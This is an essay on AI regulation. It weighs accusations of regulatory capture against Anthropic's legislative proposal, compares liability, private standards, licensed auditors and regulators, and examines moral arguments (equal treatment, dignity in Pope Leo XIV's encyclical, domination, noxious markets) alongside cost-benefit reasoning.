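In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed federal legislation for the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

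Sacks had made similar accusations for months. In September he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested somebody had orchestrated the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure started the new push for regulation. Sacks also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). They don't need permission, but the earlier example of two developers racing to release shows why few would slow down alone.

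The economic case behind the charge is that complying with a rule is largely a fixed cost, which large companies can bear more easily. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, cites Stigler and the example of Philip Morris, which sold half of America's cigarettes and lobbied for a law banning billboards and free samples. New brands needed such marketing more than Marlboro did. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018, in remarks quoted by Reason, that a large company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, while a small one might struggle.

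People who want regulation have also objected to Anthropic's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Both critics worry about who writes the rules, while Sacks goes further and would leave safety to the developers.

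Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought charges of hype and regulatory capture. He responds that the company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and profit. The November essay also lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily, which are some evidence of sincerity because they cost money that rivals can save. However, a company that already bears such costs gains when the law imposes them on its rivals.

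A company's motives also don't determine whether its proposal is good. The tobacco law could have both protected Philip Morris's market share and reduced smoking.

### What evidence would tell public interest from self-interest?

A rule's details are more informative than its supporters' speeches. Suppose outside testing costs each developer $20 million a year, which is 40% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, as California's SB 53 does for its strictest duties, no company has to spend more than 4% of its revenue on testing. The threshold creates a smaller problem, because a company with revenue of $499 million has a reason to stop growing or sell itself to a larger developer.

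The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who has to wait. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If only the leader must wait three months, its lead shrinks to three months. If every developer must wait three months after reaching the same level, Anthropic keeps its six-month lead.

| What to look at | Suggests public interest | Suggests self-interest |
|---|---|---|
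| Compliance costs | The rule's supporters bear a large share, relative to revenue | The heaviest burden, relative to revenue, falls on small rivals |
| Size threshold | It exempts companies whose models pose little danger | It covers harmless startups, or exempts the supporters' own riskiest work |
| New competitors | Companies keep entering the market | Entry slows, and the large developers' profit margins rise |
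| Safety tests | Independent experts write them, and supporters sometimes fail | The supporters' existing tests become the legal standard |

None of this evidence is decisive alone. A small company might train a very dangerous model, and it would then be sensible for the law to cover that company. Data on new competitors are available only after the law takes effect. Before then, legislators can propose amendments that keep the safety benefit but remove the commercial advantage, such as public funding for small developers' tests, and see whether the large developers still support the bill.

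The plan's critics have interests too. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, suggests that investors such as Sacks may want to protect their stakes in AI companies. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly, so if the plan was an attempt at regulatory capture, it had not yet succeeded.

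### The free-market objections

Two articles from the Foundation for Economic Education, a libertarian organisation, argue that governments need more proof before they act. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (August 2026), a reply to an open letter from economists, Basharzad accepts that a genuine market failure can justify intervention, but asks where the failure in AI is. He sees little sign of AI's effects in job and productivity statistics, and blames Britain's high youth unemployment on policies that made hiring expensive.

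This is a reasonable answer to people who want urgent action on jobs. Losing a job to a better technology also isn't a market failure in the narrow sense. But we can't learn from employment figures whether customers can verify safety claims or whether criminals can use a model against a hospital. Basharzad would wait for clear evidence of widespread economic harm. The delay matters little if governments can repair the damage afterwards, but a great deal if they can't.

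Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (October 2026), makes a stronger argument from regulators' incentives. Officials who approve a drug that kills someone face hearings and bad press, but when they delay a drug that would have saved someone, nobody can tell who died because of the delay. Officials therefore tend to be too cautious. An AI regulator that could block a model would have the same incentive, because nobody could identify the patients a delayed model would have helped.

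Chisholm adds that existing law covers much of what AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligence after its chatbot invented a refund policy, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Laws against fraud, discrimination and price-fixing also apply to AI. He would allow a rule made before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short, and tailor the remedy to that danger.

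Governments can also misuse their regulatory power. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected speech. For example, an official who can delay a model for 90 days could use that power to demand changes in what the model tells users about the president. Legislators can reduce the danger by requiring written reasons, setting deadlines and letting companies appeal to a court. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, supports this attention to design, finding that whether courts, regulators or private bodies make decisions matters less than whether those decisions are centralised and open to challenge.

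In an article defending markets, The Economist criticized Daron Acemoglu, an economist whose models of manipulation and slow adoption support some intervention. Forozish (2026) replies in *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* that defending today's large companies is not the same as defending markets. Forozish argues that Acemoglu's views resemble those of Adam Smith and Stigler, who both feared established companies that use the state to keep out competitors.

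Forozish also argues that distorted taxes push companies to replace workers with AI. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 plus $10,000 in payroll tax, and an AI system that does the same job costs $55,000 and is untaxed. The company saves $5,000 by choosing the AI, although the AI uses $5,000 more of society's resources. The remedy would be to correct the tax, which a supporter of free markets could accept.

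### A conservative case for rules

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in the Washington Examiner, argues that conservatives have never valued markets above everything else and have passed laws to protect families, workers' wages and national security. He is particularly worried about children who use chatbots for companionship and about a few politically biased companies influencing public opinion.

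Thayer's most useful point for Demsetz's comparison is that doing nothing also has consequences. He thinks governments waited too long to regulate social media, and that by the time they acted, the large companies' power was nearly impossible to reverse. He wants targeted rules on transparency, accountability and fair access, but Stigler's theory suggests that companies with that much power would also be well placed to shape those rules. Thayer's concern for the family is also partly a moral reason, which a measure of efficiency would not capture.

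### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand?

Many opponents of new regulation would rely on liability, which makes companies pay after they cause harm. The economist Steven Shavell set out four criteria for choosing between liability and regulation in his 1984 paper "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety":

- Who knows more about the risk? If companies know more than the regulator, liability lets them choose the right precautions.
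- Can the injurer pay? If the harm exceeds its assets, liability deters it too little.
- Are lawsuits likely? Victims may not know who hurt them, or may each have lost too little to sue.
- What does the system cost to run? Courts act only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise companies that never hurt anyone.

Knowledge and running costs generally favour liability, while the other two criteria can favour regulation. A company that is unlikely to be sued has less reason to take precautions, even if it is rich. Suppose a $2 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 million data leak from 6% to 1%, preventing $5 million of expected harm. If victims would sue and win 30% of the time, the developer would save only $1.5 million in expected damages, so it would not take the precaution. A court could correct this by awarding a little over three times the actual loss, provided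 the developer could afford it.

For AI, the criteria support different conclusions. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but nobody understands the worst risks well. Large developers could pay for the harm from most data leaks, but not for a disaster costing trillions of dollars. Customers may never notice an AI assistant's small errors. A victim who does sue may struggle to find an expert witness with no ties to the industry.

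LawAI, a group that works on law and AI, has published an argument that liability is the best tool for many of these problems. The argument was a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply liability consistently. Ramakrishnan is more sympathetic to courts than Frazier and defends negligence law as the main basis for suing AI developers. If a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, he would let the victim's case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness.

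Yet Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone would be inadequate and sometimes harmful. A developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that victims can use against it, so the threat of lawsuits discourages the research that society most needs. A company that already faces a ruinous judgment may also take bigger risks, since only a huge success could save it and it has nothing more to lose. He suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to investigate dangers, but thinks governments must also require safety work in advance.

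Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, reached the same conclusion in his reply to Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale. He agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but called the choice between liability and regulation a false dichotomy, because aviation needs both. He had argued similarly at a Senate hearing in 2023, where Josh Hawley said that agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Marcus says Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

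### Four responses to one failure

Suppose developers tell customers they test their assistants for serious flaws, but customers cannot check. Governments could leave customers to sue after something goes wrong. They could also rely on private standards, which developers write together and promise to follow. Such standards use the developers' expertise and cost little, but careless companies don't have to join. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, add that voluntary standards can weaken political support for binding rules by making a problem look solved.

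Hadfield and Freedman prefer licensed private auditors. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that an AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. Private organisations would compete for licences to check that developers achieve those outcomes, and the government could withdraw a licence. Similarly, a private body regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. A bill in Ohio would have courts presume that audited developers took reasonable care, unless the victim proves otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach.

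If developers can choose their auditor, lenient auditors may win the most business, as lenient credit-rating agencies did before 2008. Letting developers choose would do more harm under the Ohio bill, since a weak audit would also help the developer in court. A government could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

The fourth response is a regulator that tests models itself before release. It can cover every developer and act before anyone is hurt, but it is the most exposed to capture and excessive caution.

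The table compares the four using the earlier figures, in which a test gains $8 a month per customer. The shares and running costs are invented. The last column is the share multiplied by $8, minus the running cost.

| Response | Developers that test properly | Running cost per customer | Net gain per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Liability | 30% | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| Private standard | 40% | $0.50 | $2.70 |
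| Licensed auditors | 80% | $2.00 | $4.40 |
| Regulator | 90% | $4.00 | $3.20 |

Licensed auditors have the highest net gain here, although the regulator gets more developers to test. If developers could shop for lenient auditors and only 50% tested properly, the auditors' net gain would fall to $2.00, below that of both the regulator and the private standard. If regulatory capture cut the share of developers testing under the regulator to 50%, the regulator's net gain would disappear. A government can also combine responses, and Shavell concluded that liability and regulation usually work best together.

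### A test for proposed rules

Legislators can apply these arguments to any proposal in five steps:

1. Name the failure. "AI is dangerous" is too vague. "Outsiders cannot check developers' safety claims" identifies who lacks what information.
2. Show its size. Where nobody knows the probability of harm, supporters can calculate how high it would have to be, as with the $1 billion precaution, which was worth its cost if the risk of disaster was above one in 5,000.
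3. Show that the remedy fits. Outside testing fits unverifiable claims. Amodei's waiting period doesn't, so its supporters have to justify it by a different failure, the race between developers.
4. Compare the alternatives as they would really work. These include existing law and doing nothing, and the estimates should allow for capture and for companies that evade the rule.
5. Set a date for review, and decide now what evidence would lead to changing or repealing the rule.

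For AI the review should come early, perhaps after two years, because a test that suits today's models may miss the dangers of the next ones. Legislators also have to decide whether the rule expires or continues if they fail to act on the review. Expiry prevents a captured rule from surviving through neglect, but it lets companies get rid of a good rule by blocking a vote. Continuing the rule avoids the second problem but allows the first. Expiry therefore suits rules that mostly restrict entry, while rules that mostly prevent irreversible harm should stay in force until Congress replaces them.

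## What do moral justifications object to that market failure does not?

Some rules that nearly everybody supports, such as a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, would fail the first step of that test because their supporters could not name a market failure that justifies them. In *When to Regulate AI*, Chesterman separates market reasons for regulating from moral ones, and accepts that rules made for moral reasons sometimes impose extra costs.

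Chesterman, a legal scholar, gives three examples. Discrimination by race or gender is illegal even where it is "efficient" by some other measure. A ban on machines that decide whom to kill does not depend on the machines being worse than soldiers at obeying the law of armed conflict. Certain public decisions belong to judges and politicians even if an AI system would decide better. Suppose human judges get 94% of benefit appeals right and an AI system gets 97% right. The system would make three fewer wrong decisions in every hundred, but Chesterman thinks the legitimacy of such rulings also depends on who makes them, because people can hold an office-holder to account.

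Chesterman's examples rest on different moral ideas. Moral arguments about AI rely mostly on four: equal treatment, dignity, freedom from domination, and limits on what people should buy and sell.

### When discrimination is profitable

Some discrimination is profitable, and competition encourages it. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition discourages prejudice, but his argument covers only cases where discrimination loses money, as when an employer turns away good workers because of their race and pays more for the same work.

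Suppose an AI hiring tool predicts which applicants will quit within a year. In one job, 30% of women and 20% of men quit that soon, and each departure costs the employer $20,000. Hiring a man therefore saves $2,000 on average, so the tool ranks men above equally qualified women. The figures are accurate, and an employer who ignores them will have higher costs than its rivals. But 70% of the women would have stayed, and the tool ranks them lower because the other 30% would leave.

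The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar practice in 1978. The Los Angeles water and power department had deducted more from women's pay than from men's for their pensions, because women live longer on average. The Court accepted this generalisation but held that its truth did not justify applying it to individual women, many of whom would not outlive the average man.

Economists can object to some discrimination that is based on accurate predictions. If women expect a hiring tool to reject them, fewer may train for the job, and everybody loses the work they would have done. But this objection doesn't apply where the tool has no such effect. Better information, the usual remedy for an information problem, could even make things worse. A tool that predicted which applicants would become disabled would make fewer mistakes than one that relied on crude averages, but it would shut out the people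 disability law protects.

### Dignity and the Pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), on May 25, 2026. It is about AI, and its central moral idea is dignity, the worth that every person has regardless of how useful they are to others. Abbott (2026) writes in *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing* that Leo wants economic and technological systems to serve people and worries that they will turn people into disposable inputs or data profiles that companies can manipulate.

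Leo's main example is work, which he calls "a normal path toward maturity, development and personal fulfillment" (quoted by the philosopher Peter Singer in Nepal News' *The Pope’s AI Vision and Its Limits*, 2026). Leo fears that AI will strip jobs of skill, put workers under automated surveillance and make them keep pace with machines.

Suppose a call centre uses AI to score its employees' tone of voice and set the length of every pause between calls. It pays $2 an hour extra for this, and the staff, who know the terms and could work elsewhere, accept. An economist would normally conclude that the $2 makes up for the unpleasantness. Leo objects to how the company treats people, so a higher wage does not answer the objection.

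A payment would not settle Leo's worry about unemployment either. Suppose AI can do a clerk's $50,000 job for $5,000, and the employer offers her $40,000 a year to stay at home. If she accepts, she is better off by her own judgment and the employer saves $5,000. An economist could say she has already put a price on what work meant to her. Leo would reply that a society that pays large numbers of people to be idle loses something those individual prices don't measure, because he sees work as a good for families and communities too.

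According to Abbott's summary of the letter, Leo wants justice to shape finance, production and consumption from the beginning. He rejects the approach, favoured by many economists, of letting markets produce as much as possible and then having governments share the gains. He calls for retraining, a say for workers in production decisions, taxes that fall more heavily on those with greater resources, and independent review of AI. He would treat data as partly a common good. He also wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition that he sees in business as well as in war.

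### How Acemoglu and Abbott answered

Daron Acemoglu welcomed the letter three days later in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Acemoglu, 2026), and agreed with Leo that technology is never neutral. But he thought Leo had not asked the most important question, which is what AI should be designed to do.

In Arab News' *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, Acemoglu objects that the whole industry aims to copy human abilities and automate human tasks. People learn from a few examples, while AI models need enormous amounts of data and are good at finding patterns in it. He therefore thinks AI would add more by doing what people cannot, such as helping an electrician diagnose a fault.

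He doubts that redistribution can repair the damage. Four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and eliminated many middle-skill jobs, and productivity growth was still disappointing. He calls for antitrust action against dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements workers, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for people over the data AI systems depend on.

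Acemoglu's premise that human and machine abilities differ so much looks weaker as models take on more expert work. But governments can still choose which kinds of AI to fund, even if machines could do everything. It is harder for Acemoglu to explain why companies would neglect tools that help workers if those tools are more productive. He blames an ideology of control and a conviction that machines are uniformly better, but this explanation is difficult to test.

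Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, shares Leo's moral aims and accepts that people should judge markets morally. His objection is that the letter confuses moral ends with economic means. Drawing on the historian Thomas Woods, he argues that Catholic doctrine can establish that workers deserve concern, but cannot establish whether a minimum wage or a tax will help them. He makes several economic points:

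- Prices bring together scattered information about what is scarce and what people want, which officials often lack.
- Everybody can see the job that a machine replaces, while the lower prices and new businesses that follow are spread out and slow to appear. Poor households gain a lot from cheap necessities because they spend more of their income on them.
- Rules that make hiring riskier protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those looking for a first one.
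- Public control of data could give governments a tool for surveillance and favouritism.

Abbott also gives the familiar warnings about regulatory capture and about compliance costs that only large companies can bear. He still wants the law to punish force, fraud, theft and coercion, and his shorter column for Catholic readers, *Mercados, misericordia y verdadera prudencia* (Abbott, 2026), adds violations of privacy to that list.

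Acemoglu and Abbott both distrust redistribution. Acemoglu thinks it has failed to make up for automation, while Abbott thinks higher taxes discourage the investment that raises wages. Much of their dispute is about whether the gains from automation reach ordinary workers, an empirical question that Leo's moral premise cannot answer.

Abbott's argument works well against policies justified only by their results. If a retraining programme costs $6,000 per worker and nobody gets a job from it, Leo has no reason to defend it. The argument works less well against rules meant to forbid a kind of treatment. Raising the cost of hiring, for example, does not make a ban on racial discrimination a failure.

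### Power that nobody abuses

A customer can also depend on a company that treats everyone well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a school of thought, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, that defines freedom as independence from arbitrary power. On this view, being subject to a master who can interfere with you whenever he likes is domination, and it makes you unfree even if he never interferes.

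Eighteenth-century Americans used this argument against Britain. The tax they paid might be only a penny, but the government that took it had the power to take their last penny. When Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, it also declared that it could impose any taxes it wished. An article in Persuasion compares Parliament to a "kindly boss". A rival tradition holds that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, so a colonist whom Parliament left alone would have had no complaint.

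Suppose Tom has moved his accounts, client messages and calendar to Mara's AI assistant. Her terms let her close any user's account without giving a reason, and moving elsewhere would cost him $8,000. She charges a fair price and has never closed an account unfairly. If there is a 0.1% chance that she will unfairly close Tom's this year, his expected loss is $8, which hardly justifies a law. Pettit would still object that Tom's business depends on Mara's goodwill. Tom may also be reluctant to criticise her in public, which the $8 does not include. The remedy would be to limit her power, for example by requiring written reasons, an independent appeal and an easy way for him to take his data elsewhere.

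Leo used similar language about AI in August 2026. He told Catholic legislators that there is "a subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen and when platforms shape public debate without accountability (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). Some leaders of AI companies partly agree. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Amodei's good intentions would not satisfy Pettit, because Amodei could change his mind or lose his job.

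Domination overlaps with market power, and competition can reduce both. Satz (2023), in *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, recalls Adam Smith's view that markets freed workers from dependence on a single lord by giving them a thousand customers. But competition among developers does little to help a job applicant, because the employer chooses the hiring tool.

Critics think this standard of freedom is too strict, because almost anyone has some power to interfere with somebody else. Its defenders reply that power stops being arbitrary once laws and courts reliably control it. This argument for regulating developers also supports legal limits on regulators, because an official who could block a model without giving reasons would dominate its developer.

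### What people should not buy and sell

The philosopher Debra Satz has a broader theory of when a market is objectionable. Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, gives four marks of what she calls a noxious market:

- Weak agency: people know too little about what they are agreeing to, or somebody else agrees on their behalf. A parent who buys a talking AI toy makes the choice for the child who will confide in it.
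- Vulnerability: one side needs the deal so badly that it will accept almost any terms. A new widow might be in this position if a company offers her a chatbot that imitates her husband.
- Extreme harm to individuals: the market leaves people without a minimum level of well-being or control over their own lives.
- Extreme harm to society: the market undermines people's ability to deal with one another as equals, for instance by making them servile.

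Satz accepts that economics can handle several of these concerns, since weak agency is often an information problem and harm to bystanders is an externality. But she finds it hard to express equal status in economic terms. Equal status means that people can make claims on one another without anyone's permission.

Satz's clearest example is the sale of votes. Suppose an AI developer gives a free subscription worth $240 to anyone who votes for its favourite candidate, and a citizen who otherwise never votes accepts. Both gain. An economist could object that the sale affects every other citizen, but that objection would fail if the candidate's policies made everybody richer. Satz's objection would still hold, because a market in votes would give the rich more power over the poor and would treat a share in governing the country as private property.

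She also notes that economists tend to respond to a failing market by repairing it or adding another, such as a market in pollution permits, but that a society should sometimes shut a market down. Fleurbaey (2023), an economist, agrees with her that efficiency and market failure are not enough to judge markets by.

Satz (2023) applies the argument to work. Adam Smith thought that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the ability to judge public affairs. In the 1960s the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba found that workers whose employers consulted them felt more able to deal with government. An AI system that dictates every step of a job might therefore harm democracy even if the job pays well. The evidence is only suggestive, because confident people may be more likely to get jobs where they are consulted.

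The philosopher Michael Sandel puts more weight on the things being sold. *What Money Can't Buy* (Sandel, 1998) distinguishes two objections to markets. The objection from coercion is that poverty can leave people with no real choice, as when a peasant sells a kidney to feed his family. A fairer distribution of wealth would remove this problem. The objection from corruption is that buying and selling degrades certain things. It applies to rich and poor alike, so if selling kidneys violates the human body, it is also wrong for a millionaire to sell one.

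Satz replied to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that the corruption objection does little to settle what the law should allow. A paid carer can love the child she looks after, and a believer can sell a Bible without thinking its price measures its worth. Satz makes an exception for the few goods that a sale destroys, such as friendship. Sandel also treats whether to ban a sale as a separate question, because prohibition can do more harm than the trade it prevents.

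### Testing both approaches on four cases

The two approaches agree when a seller hides a danger, and they separate as the parties become better informed or the technology more accurate.

| Case | Is there a market failure? | Is there a moral objection? | Where the approaches part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed safety defect | Yes, buyers cannot judge the product | Yes, the seller deceives people who cannot protect themselves | After disclosure, when informed buyers accept the risk |
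| Accurate but discriminatory hiring tool | Usually not | Yes, it denies people equal treatment | The moral objection remains however accurate the tool is |
| Companion app for fully informed adults | No, unless the app shaped what they want | Disputed | Whether a trade that both sides understand can still be wrong |
| Machine that chooses whom to kill | Yes, if it harms more bystanders than soldiers would | Yes, if a human must take responsibility for killing | When the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers |

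Suppose a developer admits that its assistant sometimes leaks files and cuts the price by $10 a month. Buyers now know the risk, so the information problem is gone. Satz (2010) discusses a similar choice on the *Titanic*, where, in her account, passengers could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. She does not think protecting people from their own decisions is a strong reason to forbid the cheaper ticket. But if the law allows it, employers can make their staff travel on it. Similarly, an employer could save $10 a month by putting its staff's medical records into the leaky assistant. Satz's argument supports a minimum standard that nobody can waive. An economist might reach the same rule by treating the staff as third parties to the purchase, so the disagreement here is small.

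With the hiring tool, equal treatment costs the employer $2,000 for each woman it hires in place of a man. Supporters of the moral rule should admit that somebody pays this, whether shareholders, customers or other workers. They think the cost is worth bearing, and a study of quit rates could not prove them wrong.

Moral arguments are least settled on the companion app, where 400 subscribers stayed after learning exactly how it worked. Leo would probably object to the product itself, since he warned in August against "reducing persons and relationships to data and simulations". An argument from corruption is hard to make because, even if a sale destroys friendship, the 400 know they are not buying friendship and may enjoy the app as others enjoy a novel. Satz's concern about vulnerability supports giving lonely people better alternatives.

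The objection from domination is that the company can change an AI companion's personality overnight. Users of the app Replika were distraught in 2023 when its maker restricted romantic conversations. A duty to give notice of such changes would reduce that power without banning the app.

Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 1,000 strikes and a killing machine wrongly kills 6. An economist who counts those deaths as an externality would prefer the machine. Chesterman's moral reason would still rule it out, though four more civilians would then die per 1,000 strikes, and those people have a moral claim too. Leo also warns that technology which lets people attack "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. If easier attacks doubled the number of strikes to 2,000, the machine would kill 12 civilians instead of 10, and the economist would oppose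 it too.

### Can the law rest on morals that people dispute?

The main objection to all four grounds is that reasonable people disagree about them, while a law binds everyone. An adult who likes his AI companion has a fair complaint if the government takes it away because other people think friendship should not be sold.

Such disagreement quickly appears in the replies to the encyclical, even among people who admire it. Singer agrees with Leo that the market will not direct AI towards the common good and that regulation is urgent. But he rejects an ethics built only on human dignity, because it leaves out animals and would leave out AI systems if they became conscious. Abbott shares Leo's concern for the poor but opposes most of his policies. Societies also differ. Chesterman describes the United States as favouring markets, the European Union human rights and China a strong state.

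One reply is that some moral judgements are hardly disputed. Satz observes that nobody defends the outright sale of votes, although one can argue that it is efficient. Almost nobody defends slavery or refusing to hire people because of their race. People can also support the same rule for different reasons. A Catholic might oppose secret surveillance of workers because it offends the workers' dignity, while a follower of Pettit might oppose it because it puts workers in their employer's power. The legislature does not have to choose between these reasons.

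This reply covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because people who agree on a principle often disagree about how to apply it. Most people would condemn a hiring tool that marks applicants down for being Black. They disagree about a tool that never considers race but prefers applicants who live near the office, if few Black families live there. Legislators who want to rely on shared morals can ban the first tool with some confidence, but they have to take a side on the second. Whether broad agreement also makes a rule last is a separate question. Economists cannot avoid moral disputes by appealing to efficiency if that standard itself contains moral judgements.

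## Is the market-failure case itself free of moral judgement?

An economist who supports a rule because it is efficient takes people's wants as given and looks for ways to satisfy them better. This assumes that it is good for people to get what they want, which few would reject outright. Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach*, accept that the economic case for markets is an ethical one for this reason. Economists make more disputable assumptions when they compare one person's gain with another's loss, put a price on harm, and decide which losses count as harm.

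### Efficient outcomes with losers

An outcome can be Pareto efficient and still terrible. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Shoppers switch to the blue apples that her rival Bob grows, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann starves. The outcome was Pareto efficient before the switch and still is afterwards, because feeding Ann would leave Bob worse off, so no market failure has occurred.

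When a translator loses her customers to an AI model, economists call her loss a pecuniary externality because it reaches her only through prices, and they don't treat it as a reason to intervene.

Yet the model's arrival isn't a Pareto improvement, since the translator is worse off. Almost every real change, including almost every regulation, makes somebody worse off, so economists use a looser test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. If the model saves local businesses $100,000 a year and costs the translator $40,000, its arrival passes even if nobody compensates her.

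This looser test is the basis of cost-benefit analysis, but it drops the requirement that nobody lose, which made Pareto's standard so easy to accept. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long objected that a merely potential improvement may not be desirable. Each policy in a series could enrich the wealthy a lot and cost the poor a little, and all would pass the test even as the poor became destitute.

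### The same loss at $10 and at $1,000

Cost-benefit analysis usually measures a harm by what people would pay to avoid it. Suppose a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their money, so losing 1% of it hurts a poor person as much as a rich one. Rosa has $1,000 and Hugh has $100,000. A leak of their private conversations with a chatbot would upset them equally, and each would pay 1% of their money to prevent it, which is $10 for Rosa and $1,000 for Hugh.

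If a developer could earn $50 by selling either person's conversations, selling Rosa's would pass the test but selling Hugh's would fail it. If it could secure only one of two databases, one holding the conversations of 99 people like Rosa and the other only Hugh's, the analysis would favour protecting Hugh, because his loss counts for $1,000 and their combined losses for $990.

Economists have a good reply when Rosa would have to pay for the protection herself. If it added $50 to her subscription, a regulator who valued her privacy at $1,000 would make her worse off by requiring it, because she would rather keep the $50. But this reply doesn't apply when the $50 is what the developer makes from selling her conversations.

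Regulators can avoid this result by using one average value for everyone, as US agencies generally do when they value a reduced risk of death. The average across these 100 people is $19.90. Exposing the 99 then counts as a loss of $1,970 and exposing Hugh as a loss of $19.90, so the regulator would protect the 99. Regulators would use the average because everyone's privacy matters equally, which is a moral judgement.

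Sunstein, writing on how to value lives, accepts that measuring welfare directly would be better in principle than adding up what people would pay. Because he finds direct measurement hard in practice, he thinks regulators should generally follow the cost-benefit figures and depart from them on grounds of welfare or distribution only in compelling cases. Regulators would again need a view about fairness to decide which cases are compelling.

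### Harm depends on who has the right

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that protecting B from harm by A also harms A. He therefore called it a mistake to treat harm as something A does to B and ask how to restrain A, as we usually do. The aim, he wrote, is "to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

In Coase's main example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth. If the rancher is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without it, so keeping it costs him $3 in lost income. Under either rule, he keeps the steer if it earns him more than $3 before counting the damage, and gives it up if it earns him less. The liability rule therefore affects who pays, but not the size of the herd.

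This holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. When bargaining is costly, whoever starts with the right often keeps it, even if the other side values it more. Medema (2020) adds that the same outcome follows from any assignment of rights only if, among other things, people's wealth doesn't limit the values they can express.

Suppose a novelist with little money could pay at most $200 to keep her book out of an AI model's training data, but would want at least $2,000 to allow its use. The book is worth $1,000 to the developer. If developers may train on whatever they like, the developer will use the book, because she can't afford to pay it enough to stop. If authors may refuse, the developer won't use the book, because her price is more than the book is worth to it. Both outcomes are efficient, so we can't use efficiency to decide which right the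 law should recognise.

The idea of an externality also covers too much unless a view about rights limits it. Posner and Sunstein (2020) argue that people lose welfare when others compromise their moral values, and that agencies should measure this loss by willingness to pay. Suppose each of the 400 contented subscribers to the companion app gains $30 a month from it, or $12,000 in total. A million strangers disapprove and would each pay two cents a month to have it banned, or $20,000 in total. If their disapproval counts in full, banning the app is efficient. Most economists would leave the disapproval out, but they need a reason other than that it isn't a real cost, because the strangers would pay to have the app banned. Posner and Sunstein accept that the law puts some moral commitments off-limits, and that the main reason to protect moral values isn't the welfare of those who hold them.

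Claassen (2016), in *Externalities as a basis for regulation*, uses John Stuart Mill's harm principle to decide which externalities justify regulation. The principle allows the state to restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Applying it requires an account of people's basic interests, which Claassen thinks economists also need before they can say that an externality justifies regulation. This approach counts the interruption of a hospital patient's treatment during a cyberattack as a harm, but not a stranger's dislike of an app.

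Claassen finds such reasoning in the US Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on the Affordable Care Act, which required most people to have health insurance. People without insurance raise costs for everybody else partly because hospitals have to treat emergencies even if the patient can't pay. Congress imposed that duty because it decided that sick people are entitled to emergency care. Without the duty, the uninsured would bear more of the cost themselves and the externality would shrink.

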